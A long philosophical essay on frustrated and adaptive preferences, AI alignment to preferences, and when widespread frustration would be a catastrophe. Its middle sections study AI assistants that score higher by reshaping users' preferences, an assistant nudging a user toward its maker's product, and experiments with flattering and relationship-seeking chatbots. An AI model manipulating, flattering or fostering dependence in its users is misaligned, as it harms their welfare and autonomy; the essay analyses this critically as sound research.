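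The preference-satisfaction theory ranks the futures in the opposite order when it comes to the arrangement. The lonely people's lives may still not be good, because their frustrated preference for feeling better may be their strongest. The exception would be people who would rather keep their bad moods than lose something else. Parfit mentions Sigmund Freud, who refused painkillers near the end of his life because he preferred thinking in torment to being pleasantly confused.

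Objective-list theories hold that certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's examples of good things include knowledge, rational activity and being a good parent, and his bad ones include being deceived and losing one's liberty or dignity. Critics call such lists élitist. A theorist can weaken this objection by adding autonomy, meaning living one's own life by informed choice. The cheerful 80% are then arguably worse off in one respect, because they can't live as they would choose. If autonomy isn't on the list, whether they are worse off depends on whether the contest takes away other things that are, such as time with their children.

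Parfit ends his appendix with a hybrid theory. Perhaps neither enjoyment nor knowledge is worth much alone, and people benefit instead from engaging in worthwhile things while strongly wanting to. On this view, the lonely future is poor even if its housing policy is sensible. The cheerful future could be quite good, as long as what people enjoy is worthwhile.

| Theory | Frustrated but content | Satisfied about the arrangement but miserable |
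|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Good | Bad |
| Preference satisfaction | Worse than the alternative would be | Good in one respect, usually bad overall |
| Objective list | Depends on the list, especially on autonomy | Depends on the list |
| Hybrid | Good if what people enjoy is worthwhile | Poor |

Only some theories of well-being count a frustrated preference as bad in itself when the person never feels the frustration. Almost all of them count it as bad when people feel it or lose friendships, knowledge or freedom because of it, though the reasons differ.

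### Preferences as evidence

The oldest objection to the preference-satisfaction theory is that it gets the order of explanation backwards. Aristotle wrote that desire depends on opinion. People want to write a great novel because they think it would be good to do, and their reason for thinking so is not that it would satisfy a desire.

Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, argues that satisfying a preference does not in itself make anyone better off. But if people are thinking about their own good, know the relevant facts and judge well, their preferences are good evidence of what would benefit them. In roughly the same way, a doctor treats a patient's report of pain as evidence of an injury. The report can mislead, but a doctor who heard the same report from 80 out of 100 patients would be foolish to ignore it.

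Most of the worry about the obedient assistants still holds on Hausman's view, because the 80% are assumed to know the facts and the matter concerns their daily lives. Like the retired homeowner, some of them want the change for other people's sake, so their preferences are not evidence about their own welfare and don't count here either.

Ordinary misjudgement is less of a problem than one might expect, because random errors pull the result towards an even split and so make the majority look smaller than it is. Suppose everyone is thinking of their own good and each person has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong about which arrangement is better for them. For 80% to favour the alternative, about 87.5% must be better off under it. Nine tenths of those people favour it correctly (78.75% of the total), and a tenth of the remaining 12.5% favour it by mistake (1.25%).

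A shared error could account for the whole 80%. Nobody in the story has lived under the caps and lotteries, so, like the orphan in the monastery, they may misjudge a life they have never tried. They might romanticize it because they are sick of the one they know.

The evidential view also changes what could show that satisfying a preference failed to benefit people. If a region tried the alternative for ten years and its people turned out lonelier, no healthier and less free, Hausman could say that their preference had been a poor guide to what was good for them. A strict preference theorist who counted only their preference for the alternative would have to say that they were better off in that respect, as long as they still wanted it.

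### Whether new satisfied people make up for frustrated ones

So far, every comparison has been between outcomes that contain the same people. But a technologically advanced civilization might create many new people, and we would then have to ask whether their satisfaction offsets anyone else's frustration.

Fehige's *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (1998) argues that if we judge a world only by the preferences in it, a satisfied preference is, other things being equal, exactly as good as no preference, while a frustrated one makes the world worse. Fehige calls this view antifrustrationism. It gives a neat answer to Parfit's case of the addictive drug, because creating a craving and then meeting it leaves you where you were, except that you now regret the addiction.

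In a hypothetical world of ten billion people, each person has, for simplicity, one preference, and all the preferences are equally strong. The prevailing arrangement frustrates eight billion of these preferences and satisfies two billion.

| | Satisfied minus frustrated | Fehige's count | Share frustrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original world | −6 billion | −8 billion | 80% |
| Add a billion satisfied people | −5 billion | −8 billion | 73% |
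| Add seven billion satisfied people | +1 billion | −8 billion | 47% |

If satisfaction can offset frustration, adding seven billion newcomers turns a bad world into a good one, even though none of the original eight billion is better off. On Fehige's count nothing has improved, which seems the better answer if the question is whether anyone has dealt with the original people's complaint. The last column also shows a weakness in measuring frustration by the share of people affected. The newcomers bring the share below half, so frustration is no longer widespread by a majority standard, even though the number of frustrated people hasn't changed. Reports that give the share should therefore give the absolute number too.

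There is still reason to satisfy preferences that already exist. *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* argues that once children are alive, thwarting their interests makes the world worse. A defender of Fehige's position can accept this while denying that creating those interests improved the world.

The doctrine notoriously implies that it would have been better if ten billion flourishing people had never existed, even if only one of their preferences was frustrated. Suppose one man wanted sunshine for his picnic and got rain, and every other preference was satisfied. That world scores slightly below zero, while an empty world scores exactly zero. The doctrine doesn't license killing these people, since that would frustrate their preferences to go on living. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism* lists Gustaf Arrhenius, Jesper Ryberg and Nils Holtug among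 the philosophers who have attacked the doctrine.

Defenders can answer that the rival view also has ugly consequences. If new satisfaction can always offset old frustration, then creating enough people with trivial, easily met wants could justify ruining the lives of everyone now alive. The Center for Reducing Suffering, which opposes trading some people's suffering for others' happiness, takes a similar position. Its *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2023) includes a reply that compares the repugnant conclusions on each side.

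Both views have bad consequences, but that is not much of an argument for either. Antifrustrationism looks too extreme as a complete account of how good a world is, because it can't allow that ten billion flourishing lives are worth a wet picnic. The objection doesn't refute a weaker claim, that creating happy people may well be good but doesn't compensate people who already existed and got nothing from it. The eight billion could agree that creating happy people is good and still complain about their own situation.

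### Preferences as the aim of AI

If preferences are at best a partial account of welfare, it seems risky to build machines whose only purpose is to satisfy them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticize this approach, which they call "preferentism". The term covers four assumptions: that human behaviour roughly maximizes preference satisfaction, that rational agents maximize expected utility, that aligning an AI system with one person means satisfying that person's preferences as fully as possible, and that aligning it with many people means doing the same for their combined preferences.

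Some of their objections repeat the philosophers' complaints in technical form. Expected utility theory requires people to pursue their preferences consistently but doesn't restrict which preferences are acceptable, so a consistent grass-counter or sadist meets its standard. The sum of people's reported preferences may not track their welfare. Other objections concern what a machine can learn, and here they cite a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that behaviour alone doesn't settle what people want, even if the machine favours simpler explanations. The same choices could come from a person trying to satisfy certain preferences or from one perversely trying to frustrate the opposite preferences.

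Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, found that most of the 94 value alignment papers they reviewed leave values undefined and use preferences as a stand-in. They think this risks reducing complicated cultural ideas to a choice between two answers. They started from four highly cited papers, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and kept the 94 that dealt seriously with value alignment. They read each one with a list of questions about its view of human values. They had expected the papers to say what values are, and added a question about this when they saw how few did.

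The sample was likely to lean toward papers that treat preferences as data. All four starting papers come from work on training systems with human feedback, and one has "human preferences" in its title, so papers that cite them will tend to treat preferences this way. The result is good evidence about that influential line of research but weaker evidence about alignment research as a whole.

The best reply to both works is that they mainly criticize thin preferences, such as those expressed by a click or a quick judgement about which of two answers is better. Parfit's global preferences are much richer. They concern how a person's life should go, and people form them by thinking about the reasons and values that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want machines to respect. The negotiated standards that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose also need some test of whether people accept them, and that test seems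 to require asking what people would rather live under.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would answer that a judgement about a standard differs from an all-things-considered preference. A mother in the obedient-assistants case may want her assistant to start her son's school file at birth while judging that no assistant should do this for anyone. An assistant that did what she wants would keep the race going. The reply still works in her case, because she also prefers a world in which nobody's assistant does it, and a count of preferences about arrangements would include that preference. The reply works less well for someone in the 20% who thinks the race is unfair but is winning it and would like it to continue. That person's judgement conflicts with their preference, and a count of frustrated preferences includes only the preference.

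## Preferences that adapt or are changed by AI

The 80% could stop being frustrated because states agreed on the caps and lotteries, or because they themselves stopped wanting them. A count of frustrated people doesn't show which of these happened, and it is even lower when preferences change. If states adopted the caps and lotteries, the 20 people in every hundred who liked the old arrangement would be frustrated, whereas nobody would be frustrated if the other 80 came to like the old arrangement too.

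### The fox and the grapes

In La Fontaine's fable, a starving fox can't reach some ripe grapes and decides they are too green. The social theorist Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), used the story to ask why satisfying people's wants should be the test of a just society if people adjust their wants to what they can get. A utilitarian who counts only satisfied preferences has to accept that the fox loses nothing by being kept from the grapes, since he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he can't have them. Elster called preferences adaptive when people form them or give them up because of what seems attainable.

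On Elster's account, the fox doesn't notice the change. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that wanting something out of reach is painful, and that dropping the want relieves the pain. People can also change their wants deliberately. A man whose eyesight rules out becoming a pilot may try to get interested in something else, and few people would call that a distortion. Elster's idea concerns only how a preference changes, and implies nothing about whether the thing wanted is good for the one who wanted it.

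The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum were more worried about people who have very little and have learned to ask for very little. Nussbaum describes a woman who carried bricks at a kiln in India for years, earning less than the men, and didn't protest. Sen and Nussbaum's "capability approach" judges how well off people are by what they are able to do and be. *Sen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance* describes the approach as considering what people have reason to value as well as what they do value. The kiln worker's lack of protest therefore doesn't show that her pay is acceptable.

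This raises the question of who decides what she has reason to value. Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, acknowledged that her list of central capabilities includes things that many women have not wanted for themselves. She replied that governments should make these things available without forcing anyone to use them.

### Who gets to call a preference adaptive

The philosopher Serene Khader objects to treating poor women as if deprivation had damaged their ability to choose. She argues that many who go along with unjust customs are knowingly bargaining, giving something up in return for food, safety or standing. The kiln worker may have thought her pay was unfair and kept quiet because she would have lost her job if she complained. In that case she preferred silence to unemployment, and nobody asked her to compare low pay with equal pay. Calling her preference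 adaptive would insult her and misreport what she wanted.

Rosa Terlazzo, another philosopher, agrees that the label can be disrespectful but wants to keep it as a tool for criticizing injustice. She proposes applying the test to the options a person had instead of the one they prefer. We can then object that the kiln worker's options were too poor without claiming that she chose badly among them.

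The objection works well against outsiders who diagnose a preference from a distance. *Sen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance* draws on a project about young people who had rejected higher education. One might have ruled out university because nobody on his street ever went, while another might want to start earning, and their refusals would look the same to an outsider. But if respect meant taking every preference at face value, people would lose their claim to something once their circumstances had stopped them wanting it. Breakey observes in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* that few people support the opposite policy of ignoring all adaptive preferences. We therefore need some way of deciding which adaptive preferences to respect.

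### Learning, resignation and manipulation

Ines, Ruth and Dana all wanted to buy a flat in the city centre, and a year later none of them does. Ines rented there for a few months and couldn't stand the noise. Ruth made two hundred applications, and all of them failed. Dana could have bought a flat, but her AI assistant, made by a company that rents out rooms in shared houses, spent the year showing her stories about miserable homeowners. Ines has learned something, Ruth has resigned herself, and Dana has been manipulated. The number of frustrated preferences is zero in all three cases, so counting them doesn't show these differences.

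One test is whether the person endorses the new preference. *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (Bruckner 2009) argues that many preferences philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are fully rational, and it separates the good from the bad by the person's own appraisal. This is fair to Ruth, who may have found that she likes renting and is glad to be done with applications. But Dana also endorses her preference, because the manipulation worked. The test could require her to endorse it after learning how she came to have it, and she might well be furious once she saw how selective the stories were.

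A bad causal history is a good reason to be suspicious of a preference, but it can't be decisive. A man who took up running because of a dishonest advertisement, and now loves it, has no reason to stop. Shaping preferences on purpose isn't always wrong either. Kanwal and Tran (2026) point out in *Constructive Alignment* that schools try to teach fairness and self-control, and that public health campaigns try to make people want to stop smoking.

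Terlazzo's attention to options suggests another check, which is to give people the option and see what they do. If someone offered Ruth a flat she could afford and she eagerly accepted, that would show her earlier lack of interest was resignation. Ines would turn it down, but so would Dana, who had the option all along, so the check doesn't distinguish her from Ines.

Each test therefore misses something, and they work better together. If a person had decent options, knows how she came by a preference and still holds it, we have little reason to discount it. Kanwal and Tran propose a similar combination for AI. They want any influence on people's preferences to keep those preferences coherent, endorsed on reflection, based on good information and protected against manipulation, and to leave people with more power over their lives. The manipulation requirement is the least helpful, because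 to apply it we would already have to know which influences are manipulative.

### When a system gains by changing preferences

Russell's concern that machines might make people's preferences easier to satisfy now has a formal version. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, on which Russell is a co-author, start from the usual way of training an AI system, in which the system maximizes a total score over time. They then let the scoring depend on the person's state of mind:

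$$U = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Here *s* is the situation in each period, *a* is what the system does, *H* is the number of periods, and *R* is the score that a person with preferences θ would give. (Strictly, θ also covers beliefs and moods.) There is only one way to work out the total if θ never changes, but if the system can change θ, somebody has to decide which preferences to use to score each period.

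In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. By his original preferences, each exposure scores −100. But the first exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and by his new preferences each one scores +100. If the system scores each period by the preferences Bob has at the time, the first exposure lowers the total by 100, the second brings it back to zero, and the total is positive from the third onwards.

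An example shows how much the choice of standard matters. A lonely man wants to see more of his friends. His AI assistant has three options over two months: do nothing, arrange evenings with his friends, or make itself such perfect company that by the end of the first month he no longer wants to see them. Arranging evenings goes badly at first because most of his friends are busy. The table adds up invented scores for the two months.

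| The assistant | By his earlier preferences | By the later preferences | By those he has each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | −2 − 2 = −4 | −1 − 1 = −2 | −2 − 2 = −4 |
| Arranges evenings with friends | −3 + 4 = 1 | −3 − 3 = −6 | −3 + 4 = 1 |
| Becomes perfect company | −4 − 4 = −8 | 6 + 6 = 12 | −4 + 6 = 2 |

The "later preferences" are the ones he would have if the assistant won him over. Becoming perfect company scores highest of the three actions by these preferences and lowest by his earlier ones. It also scores highest, by one point, if each month is scored by the preferences he has at the time, and a third month would increase that lead to three points.

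Carroll and colleagues consider simple cases in which a person has one of two possible sets of preferences and a change from one to the other can't be undone. They prove that a system that scores each period by the preferences the person has at the time will make the change if it plans far enough ahead and the changed person can be more satisfied on average than the unchanged person ever could be.

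Shorter planning isn't a reliable fix. An assistant that looked only one month ahead would do nothing for the lonely man, since both other actions start with a bigger loss. It would leave his preferences alone but fail to help him. Short planning can also sometimes cause the problem. Clickbait gets attention today but makes people distrust the recommendations later, so only a system that ignores that distrust has a reason to use it.

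Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible standards. Applied to the lonely man, they recommend the following:

| Standard | Recommended action |
|---|---|
| The preferences he has at the start | Arrange evenings |
| The preferences he has at the end | Become perfect company |
| The preferences he has in each month | Become perfect company |
| His current preferences, ignoring all later months | Do nothing |
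| The preferences he would have had if left alone | Arrange evenings |
| The preferences he has in each month, with a ban on changing them | Arrange evenings |
| The preferences a designer considers correct | Depends on the designer |
| Every set of preferences he could come to have, each of which must rate the result at least as high as doing nothing | Do nothing |

Using Bob's initial preferences as the standard gives the right answer here, but Carroll and colleagues show that it gives the wrong one in other cases. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system starts, a system that serves his initial preferences would keep him one, even if he would otherwise have changed his mind. They also adapt Parfit's case of Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would hate the life once he had it. Serving his initial preferences would mean pushing him into poetry and keeping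 him there.

We can't tell from the numbers which influence is acceptable. Suppose the man at first wants to gamble online every night. The assistant can do nothing, help him gamble more, or get him to join a choir, which he resents for a month and then loves. Every figure in the scoring table could stay the same, but most people would now approve of the action that changes him. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either accept systems that often do nothing or make moral judgements about which influences are legitimate. They take some comfort in knowing that people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of legitimate influence.

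### What experiments have measured

Carroll and colleagues argue that some existing systems are close to the riskier standards. A recommender system that maximizes clicks scores each moment by the user's preferences at that moment. Developers often train chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers, which resembles scoring by preferences at the end. Systems with an incentive to shift preferences may not actually shift them, but several recent experiments offer evidence on whether they do.

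*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang et al., 2026) reports a 28-day study, run with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The share who would choose AI for discussing personal matters rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5% (people could choose both). Every group used AI, so these overall changes could have other causes. But the researchers assigned conversation topics at random, so the difference between topics is harder to attribute to other causes. The share choosing AI rose from 31.6% to 43.2% among people told to discuss personal matters and hardly changed among those given impersonal topics.

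Shi and colleagues also ran two shorter experiments, in which people spent five minutes discussing an emotional experience with either an AI or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. Most of this gap seems to come from people warming to human company rather than from a pull towards AI. About 62% of the group that talked to a person had wanted an AI at the start, while the group that talked to the AI barely changed from its initial 68% or so. The comparison is rough because the questions before and after differed slightly.

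Some of this is probably ordinary learning, like Ines finding the city centre noisier than she expected. In the shorter experiments, people who talked to the AI rated it as more supportive than they had expected, whichever partner they had first chosen.

That explanation fits less well when the AI flatters people. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to different AI systems, or to none, for three weeks. One system supported whatever view the user took, and a neutral one offered several perspectives without taking sides. Users of the flattering system ended up closer than users of the neutral one to treating AI and their friends and family as equally good sources of advice. They were also a little less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale),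 although they spent just as much time with other people. This is almost the reverse of sour grapes, in which people devalue what they can't have, because these users were less satisfied with something they still had. In a separate experiment, 54.6% of 500 people who tried flattering, neutral and challenging systems chose to continue with the flattering one.

The most worrying result comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers adjusted a language model's internal workings to make it seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly, for instance by expressing emotion or claiming to have had experiences. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version every weekday for four weeks. People at first rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points out of 100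 more engaging than the colder ones, and this gap shrank to 4 points by the twentieth session. Yet users of the relationship-seeking versions finished the month with a stronger intention to seek AI companionship, by about 6 points, and no measurable gain in emotional or social health. Across the whole trial, 23% of people showed signs of wanting the AI more while liking it less. The researchers inferred wanting from how sad people felt when conversations ended.

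These people are a mild, real-life version of Parfit's addict, whose injections satisfy a craving without giving any pleasure. Heathwood doubted that anyone could be like that, and these people don't fully refute him, because their liking declined but didn't disappear. But they show why a company could satisfy more and more of its users' preferences without making them better off.

Some preferences change less easily. *PRISM-X* (2026) showed 530 people statements they had written about 22 months earlier on how an AI should behave, and 92% agreed that the statements still represented their preferences. This is only partly reassuring, because people tend to agree with their own past statements when they see them again, and someone can easily keep wanting an AI to be polite and accurate while their desire to talk to it changes a lot.

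None of these studies asked about anything like the arrangement for housing or schools. They all relied mainly on self-reports, and the experiments lasted four weeks at most. The studies make small shifts over a few weeks quite credible, but we can still only guess whether such shifts accumulate over decades, fade, or provoke a reaction.

### A population that has come to like its condition

Suppose the obedient assistants aim to satisfy their owners, and some do so by making their owners enjoy the contest because that is easier than winning it for them. Of every 100 people, 80 originally wanted the caps and lotteries. After ten years, 60 of those 80 have come to like things as they are, and the other 20 still want the change.

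The present arrangement frustrates 20 people in every hundred if we judge by their later preferences, and the problem is nearly over by that measure, but it still frustrates 80 if we judge by their earlier ones. Their informed preferences depend on what the 60 people whose assistants persuaded them to accept the arrangement would want if they knew the facts about both arrangements and how they had been persuaded. If 45 of them would go back to wanting the change, 65 people in every hundred would support it, and frustration would still be widespread.

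The later standard is the hardest to defend here, because any successful manipulation would count as resolving the frustration. The earlier standard does better because it still counts the original complaint, which nobody addressed. But people are allowed to change their minds. A forty-year-old dentist isn't frustrated just because he wanted to be a footballer when he was twelve, and imposing the caps on people who had sincerely stopped wanting them would frustrate their current preferences.

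Informed preferences are the best standard of the three because they can treat Ines and Dana differently. Their weakness is that the answer can depend on whether a person judges before or after she has changed. A woman who has come to love the contest might learn exactly how her assistant changed her and feel grateful, but ten years earlier the same facts might have appalled her. If her earlier and later selves would agree, we have a firm answer. Otherwise, no further fact about the arrangements will settle the question, and we would need another basis for judging, such as the view that living by one's own choices is good for people whether or not they want to.

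Such a population might also be unlikely to complain. *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that cultural change driven by AI is "self-concealing", because it alters the values by which people would recognize it as a loss. Elections and boycotts would then be poor protection, since both depend on people objecting. The argument is speculative, and it is overstated in this example, because the 20 people who still want the change can object and tell the others what happened to them. The argument is stronger after fifty years, when many people were born into the contest and assistants have shaped their tastes since childhood. They have no earlier preferences to go back to, so the only way to find out whether the arrangement frustrates them is to tell them how they came to like it and give them a real chance to try something else.

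## When widespread frustration would be a catastrophe

Fifty years of unwanted competition among obedient AI assistants might be a global catastrophe, meaning a very great harm across the world, without being an existential one. An existential catastrophe permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential. The Second World War was a global catastrophe, but humanity recovered from it. Whether the competition among assistants meets either standard depends on how much people lose and whether they can ever escape the competition.

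### What the definitions require

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they threaten and how badly they would affect each one. He called a harm endurable if people can recover from it or cope with it. A terminal harm kills people or permanently cripples them, leaving them far less able to live "the sort of life they aspire to". For example, a life sentence is a terminal harm to the prisoner. An existential risk is a threat of terminal harm to humanity as a whole. Bostrom classed a Nazi-style regime lasting a decade as endurable, but stressed that an endurable harm can still be horrible.

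The phrase about aspiration brings his definition close to the subject of frustrated preferences. People who could never again live as they want would have suffered a terminal harm, even if they were healthy and rich. But the 80% in the obedient-assistants case could in principle change the arrangement next year, so their situation is endurable.

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) tightened the definition of an existential risk to require that it threaten all or almost all future generations with either death or a permanent and drastic fall in the quality of life. He also described the "flawed realization", a kind of existential catastrophe in which nobody has to die early. Humanity develops the most powerful technology it can but uses it in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". The use is dismally flawed if humanity achieves only a small part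 of the value it could have, and irremediably flawed if there is no feasible way to put it right.

*The precipice* (Ord, 2020) describes existential catastrophe as "getting locked into a bad set of futures". The result might be a world without humans, a world without civilization, or an unrecoverable dystopia in which civilization survives in a terrible form, "with little or no value".

All of these definitions depend on permanence, which nobody can observe at the time. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) gives the example of a totalitarian regime that takes over the world with the help of AI. People might call the takeover an existential catastrophe the next day, but they would be wrong if the regime soon fell. One solution is to define the catastrophe by how much value people should expect to lose, given what they know when it happens.

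Suppose states fail to agree on the caps and lotteries. There is a 30% chance that they never will, which would halve the value of the whole future. Otherwise they agree within a century, and the loss is negligible because a century is so short compared with humanity's possible future. If we judge by what actually happens, the failure reduces the future's value by either half or almost nothing, and people may wait up to a century to find out which. In expected value, the loss is 15% from the start. Greaves mostly takes early human extinction, which would eliminate all of the future's value, as the benchmark for how bad an existential catastrophe must be, and 15% is well short of that.

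### Dystopias that nobody, a few or most people want

Ord divides unrecoverable dystopias into three types by how many of their inhabitants want them. An article on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, illustrates each type.

In an undesired dystopia, nobody wants the world they live in. The blogger Scott Alexander imagined a society with two rules. Everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must join in killing anybody who breaks either rule. Refusing to help with a killing breaks the second rule, so anyone who refuses becomes the next target. All the citizens hate the system, but it could last forever because no one can safely be the first to stop.

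This is a pure example of a collective trap. The obedient-assistants case is similar but much milder, because people who opt out lose flats instead of their lives. It also doesn't quite have the structure of an undesired dystopia, because one person in five likes the arrangement.

In an enforced dystopia, such as George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, a few people want the system and impose it on the rest. Like the electric-shock society, it frustrates most people's preferences about how they live. The main difference is that somebody benefits from keeping it going.

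A desired dystopia is harder to imagine. Bostrom's example is a technologically advanced society in which nobody is conscious. People might hand over more and more of life to AI agents, or to digital copies of human minds, that turn out to feel nothing. Competition might also favour minds without feelings if they work more efficiently. Each step could be popular, yet on many theories of welfare the result would be worthless, because nobody would be left for whom life could go well or badly.

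Even this world probably involves some frustration at the beginning. People who had themselves copied into computers presumably wanted to go on having experiences and didn't, though none of them was left to notice. But once they are gone, a count of frustrated people stays at zero.

Another of Bostrom's examples distinguishes preference satisfaction from value more clearly. A reliable genie offers humanity any future it wishes for. Everyone agrees on one and gets it, but they have chosen unwisely and the future is dismally flawed. If they would still have chosen it had they known more, a preference-satisfaction theorist has to say that nothing has gone wrong, just as they would about someone who knowingly plugs into the experience machine. People who think that consciousness, knowledge or freedom matters whether or not anyone wants it will say that this is a catastrophe even though everyone's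 preferences are satisfied.

A low frustration count is therefore no guarantee against catastrophe. It is a separate question whether a high count amounts to one.

### The argument from frustration to catastrophe

The case for calling widespread frustration a catastrophe can be set out in three premises and a conclusion:

1. A catastrophe is a very large and lasting loss of something that matters.
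2. Getting what one wants on important matters is valuable in itself, or its absence reliably signals the loss of something else that is.
3. AI could leave most people's important preferences avoidably unmet for a long time.
4. Such a future would therefore be a catastrophe.

People with different theories of welfare can accept premise 2 because of its "or". A preference theorist accepts the first half, and Hausman, who treats preferences as evidence of what benefits people, can accept the second. A hedonist will accept the premise only if frustrated people are usually less happy, and so will reject it for the cheerful 80%. Premise 3 is largely an empirical claim, but we can assume it for now to test the rest of the argument.

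Even then, the conclusion doesn't follow. Premise 3 implies that the loss is widespread and lasting, but premise 1 also requires it to be very large. Most people could go for decades without something important to them and still lose only a little. The argument needs a further premise about the size of the loss.

### How large the loss would be

Suppose eight billion people each lose a quarter of the value of every year for fifty years:

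$$8 \text{ billion} \times 0.25 \times 50 = 100 \text{ billion life-years}$$

If a disaster instead killed one billion people forty years early, they would lose 40 billion life-years. Anyone would call that a catastrophe, and by this calculation the frustration is two and a half times as bad.

All of these figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on the quarter. If the contest takes away a quarter of each year's value, a woman in the obedient-assistants case would trade fifty years under the contest for as few as 37.5 under the caps and lotteries. Few people would give up twelve and a half years of life for a fairer chance at a flat, but someone who never gets a home of her own, and hardly sees her children because she is always competing on their behalf, might consider it.

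The sum is also based on everybody losing. If the 80% would each gain a quarter of each year's value from the change and the 20% would each lose a quarter, keeping the contest causes a net loss of 60 billion life-years. For that loss to equal the billion deaths, each person would have to gain or lose about a sixth of each year's value, or more than eight years out of fifty. That is a lot to lose from a bad way of allocating flats and school places, so the comparison works only if the frustration extends to much of what people care about.

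Some philosophers reject such sums because they deny that small losses to many people can together match a great loss to a few. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T.M. Scanlon imagines an accident at a television station during a World Cup match. Equipment has fallen on a worker called Jones, who is getting extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuing him before the match ends would interrupt the broadcast for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him at once, however many people are watching.

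If Scanlon is right, the total of 100 billion life-years proves nothing by itself. But missing fifteen minutes of football is almost no loss compared with what Jones suffers, whereas in the calculation each frustrated person loses the equivalent of 12.5 years and each person killed loses forty. Many people who agree with Scanlon about Jones would still add up losses this close in size. A permanently disabling injury is less bad than a death, but it isn't absurd to think that some number of such injuries would be worse than one death.

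The objection is much stronger if each person loses only 1% of each year's value. Over the fifty years, that is half a year each, or four billion life-years in total, which equals the loss from killing 100 million people who each had forty years left to live. It is very hard to believe that a slight worsening of everyone's life is as bad as 100 million deaths. So the argument should rest on a serious loss to each person, and the total can show how far the harm extends.

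### Comparisons with the present and the past

Many people today dislike their housing, work and governments, but few call this a catastrophe. It might seem inconsistent to call the same complaints a catastrophe fifty years from now.

Some people today feel dissatisfied without having a frustrated preference, and some frustration is unavoidable. People do commonly use the word "catastrophe" when some go without something vital that others could easily have provided, as in a famine when there is food in the warehouses. But the objection still has some force, because in ordinary speech a catastrophe makes people worse off than they were. The 80% are richer than their grandparents, and are worse off only compared with how they would live under an arrangement that nobody has ever tried.

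Bostrom's idea of a flawed realization uses that second comparison, between what humanity gets and what it could have had. This seems right for judging how much is at stake. As many children may die when a village never receives a vaccine it could easily have had as when someone destroys the supply. People who prefer the ordinary meaning could call the obedient-assistants case an enormous missed opportunity and would have about as much reason to prevent it. But anyone who counts missed opportunities has to count today's as well. If half the population was already avoidably frustrated before the assistants arrived, the assistants are responsible for at most the increase from 50% to 80%.

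The economist Robin Hanson argues that values have always changed from one era to the next, and that our ancestors would have disliked much about the way we live. He thinks much of the fear of AI is really fear of a future whose inhabitants won't share our values. A devout medieval farmer would probably have been appalled by our religious indifference. We don't call the modern world a catastrophe for that reason, so it would be biased to call a future world a catastrophe because it would appal us.

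Hanson's argument is a good reason not to judge the future by our own tastes, but it does little to excuse the obedient-assistants case. The farmer objects to how other people will live long after his death, while the 80% object to how they themselves have to live. A count of frustrated preferences covers the people alive at each date. Hanson's argument would apply only if the people living under the arrangement liked it.

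It therefore applies much better to a population that has come to enjoy the contest, or to a society of machines that isn't conscious. Someone who still thinks those cases are catastrophes can't appeal to the inhabitants' frustrated preferences and has to defend a claim about what is valuable. Hanson's own earlier work gives some reason for worry here. Bostrom cites two of Hanson's papers from the 1990s to show how competition among machine intelligences, or a race to colonize space that burns up resources, might waste a good future.

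### Recovery and permanence

People who are frustrated today may get what they want later. Such a recovery would rule out an existential catastrophe, but the frustration could still have been a global one, because reform wouldn't give back the lost years and many of the 80% would have died before it came.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish between how severe a collapse is, how long it lasts, and whether people can recover from it. A collapse can last for centuries and still be recoverable. They add that failing to recover by some date doesn't prove that recovery is impossible, and that anyone who claims a collapse is permanent has to explain what rules out recovery. So fifty years of frustration is weak evidence that it will last forever.

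Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that states agree to the caps and lotteries. The contest then has about a 36% chance of lasting fifty years. Its chance of lasting five hundred years is only about one in 24,000:

$$0.98^{500} \approx 0.00004$$

Bostrom makes a similar point about futures in which civilization stagnates or keeps collapsing and recovering. The longer the period we consider, the more likely it is that something breaks the pattern.

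Now suppose the yearly chance of agreement starts at 2% but halves every decade. The contest then has about a two-in-three chance of never ending. No dramatic event marks the change, and for the first decade nobody could tell the two cases apart. The chance might fall because people come to like the contest, or because governments come to depend on taxing it. For a frustrated population, it therefore matters whether reform is becoming less likely, not just whether it is still possible.

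In a passage that Bostrom quotes, Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, though most people think the reverse. His reason was that only the war that kills everyone ends human history, which might otherwise have gone on for a billion years. By the same reasoning, the difference between fifty years of frustration and endless frustration is far bigger than the difference between fifty years and none.

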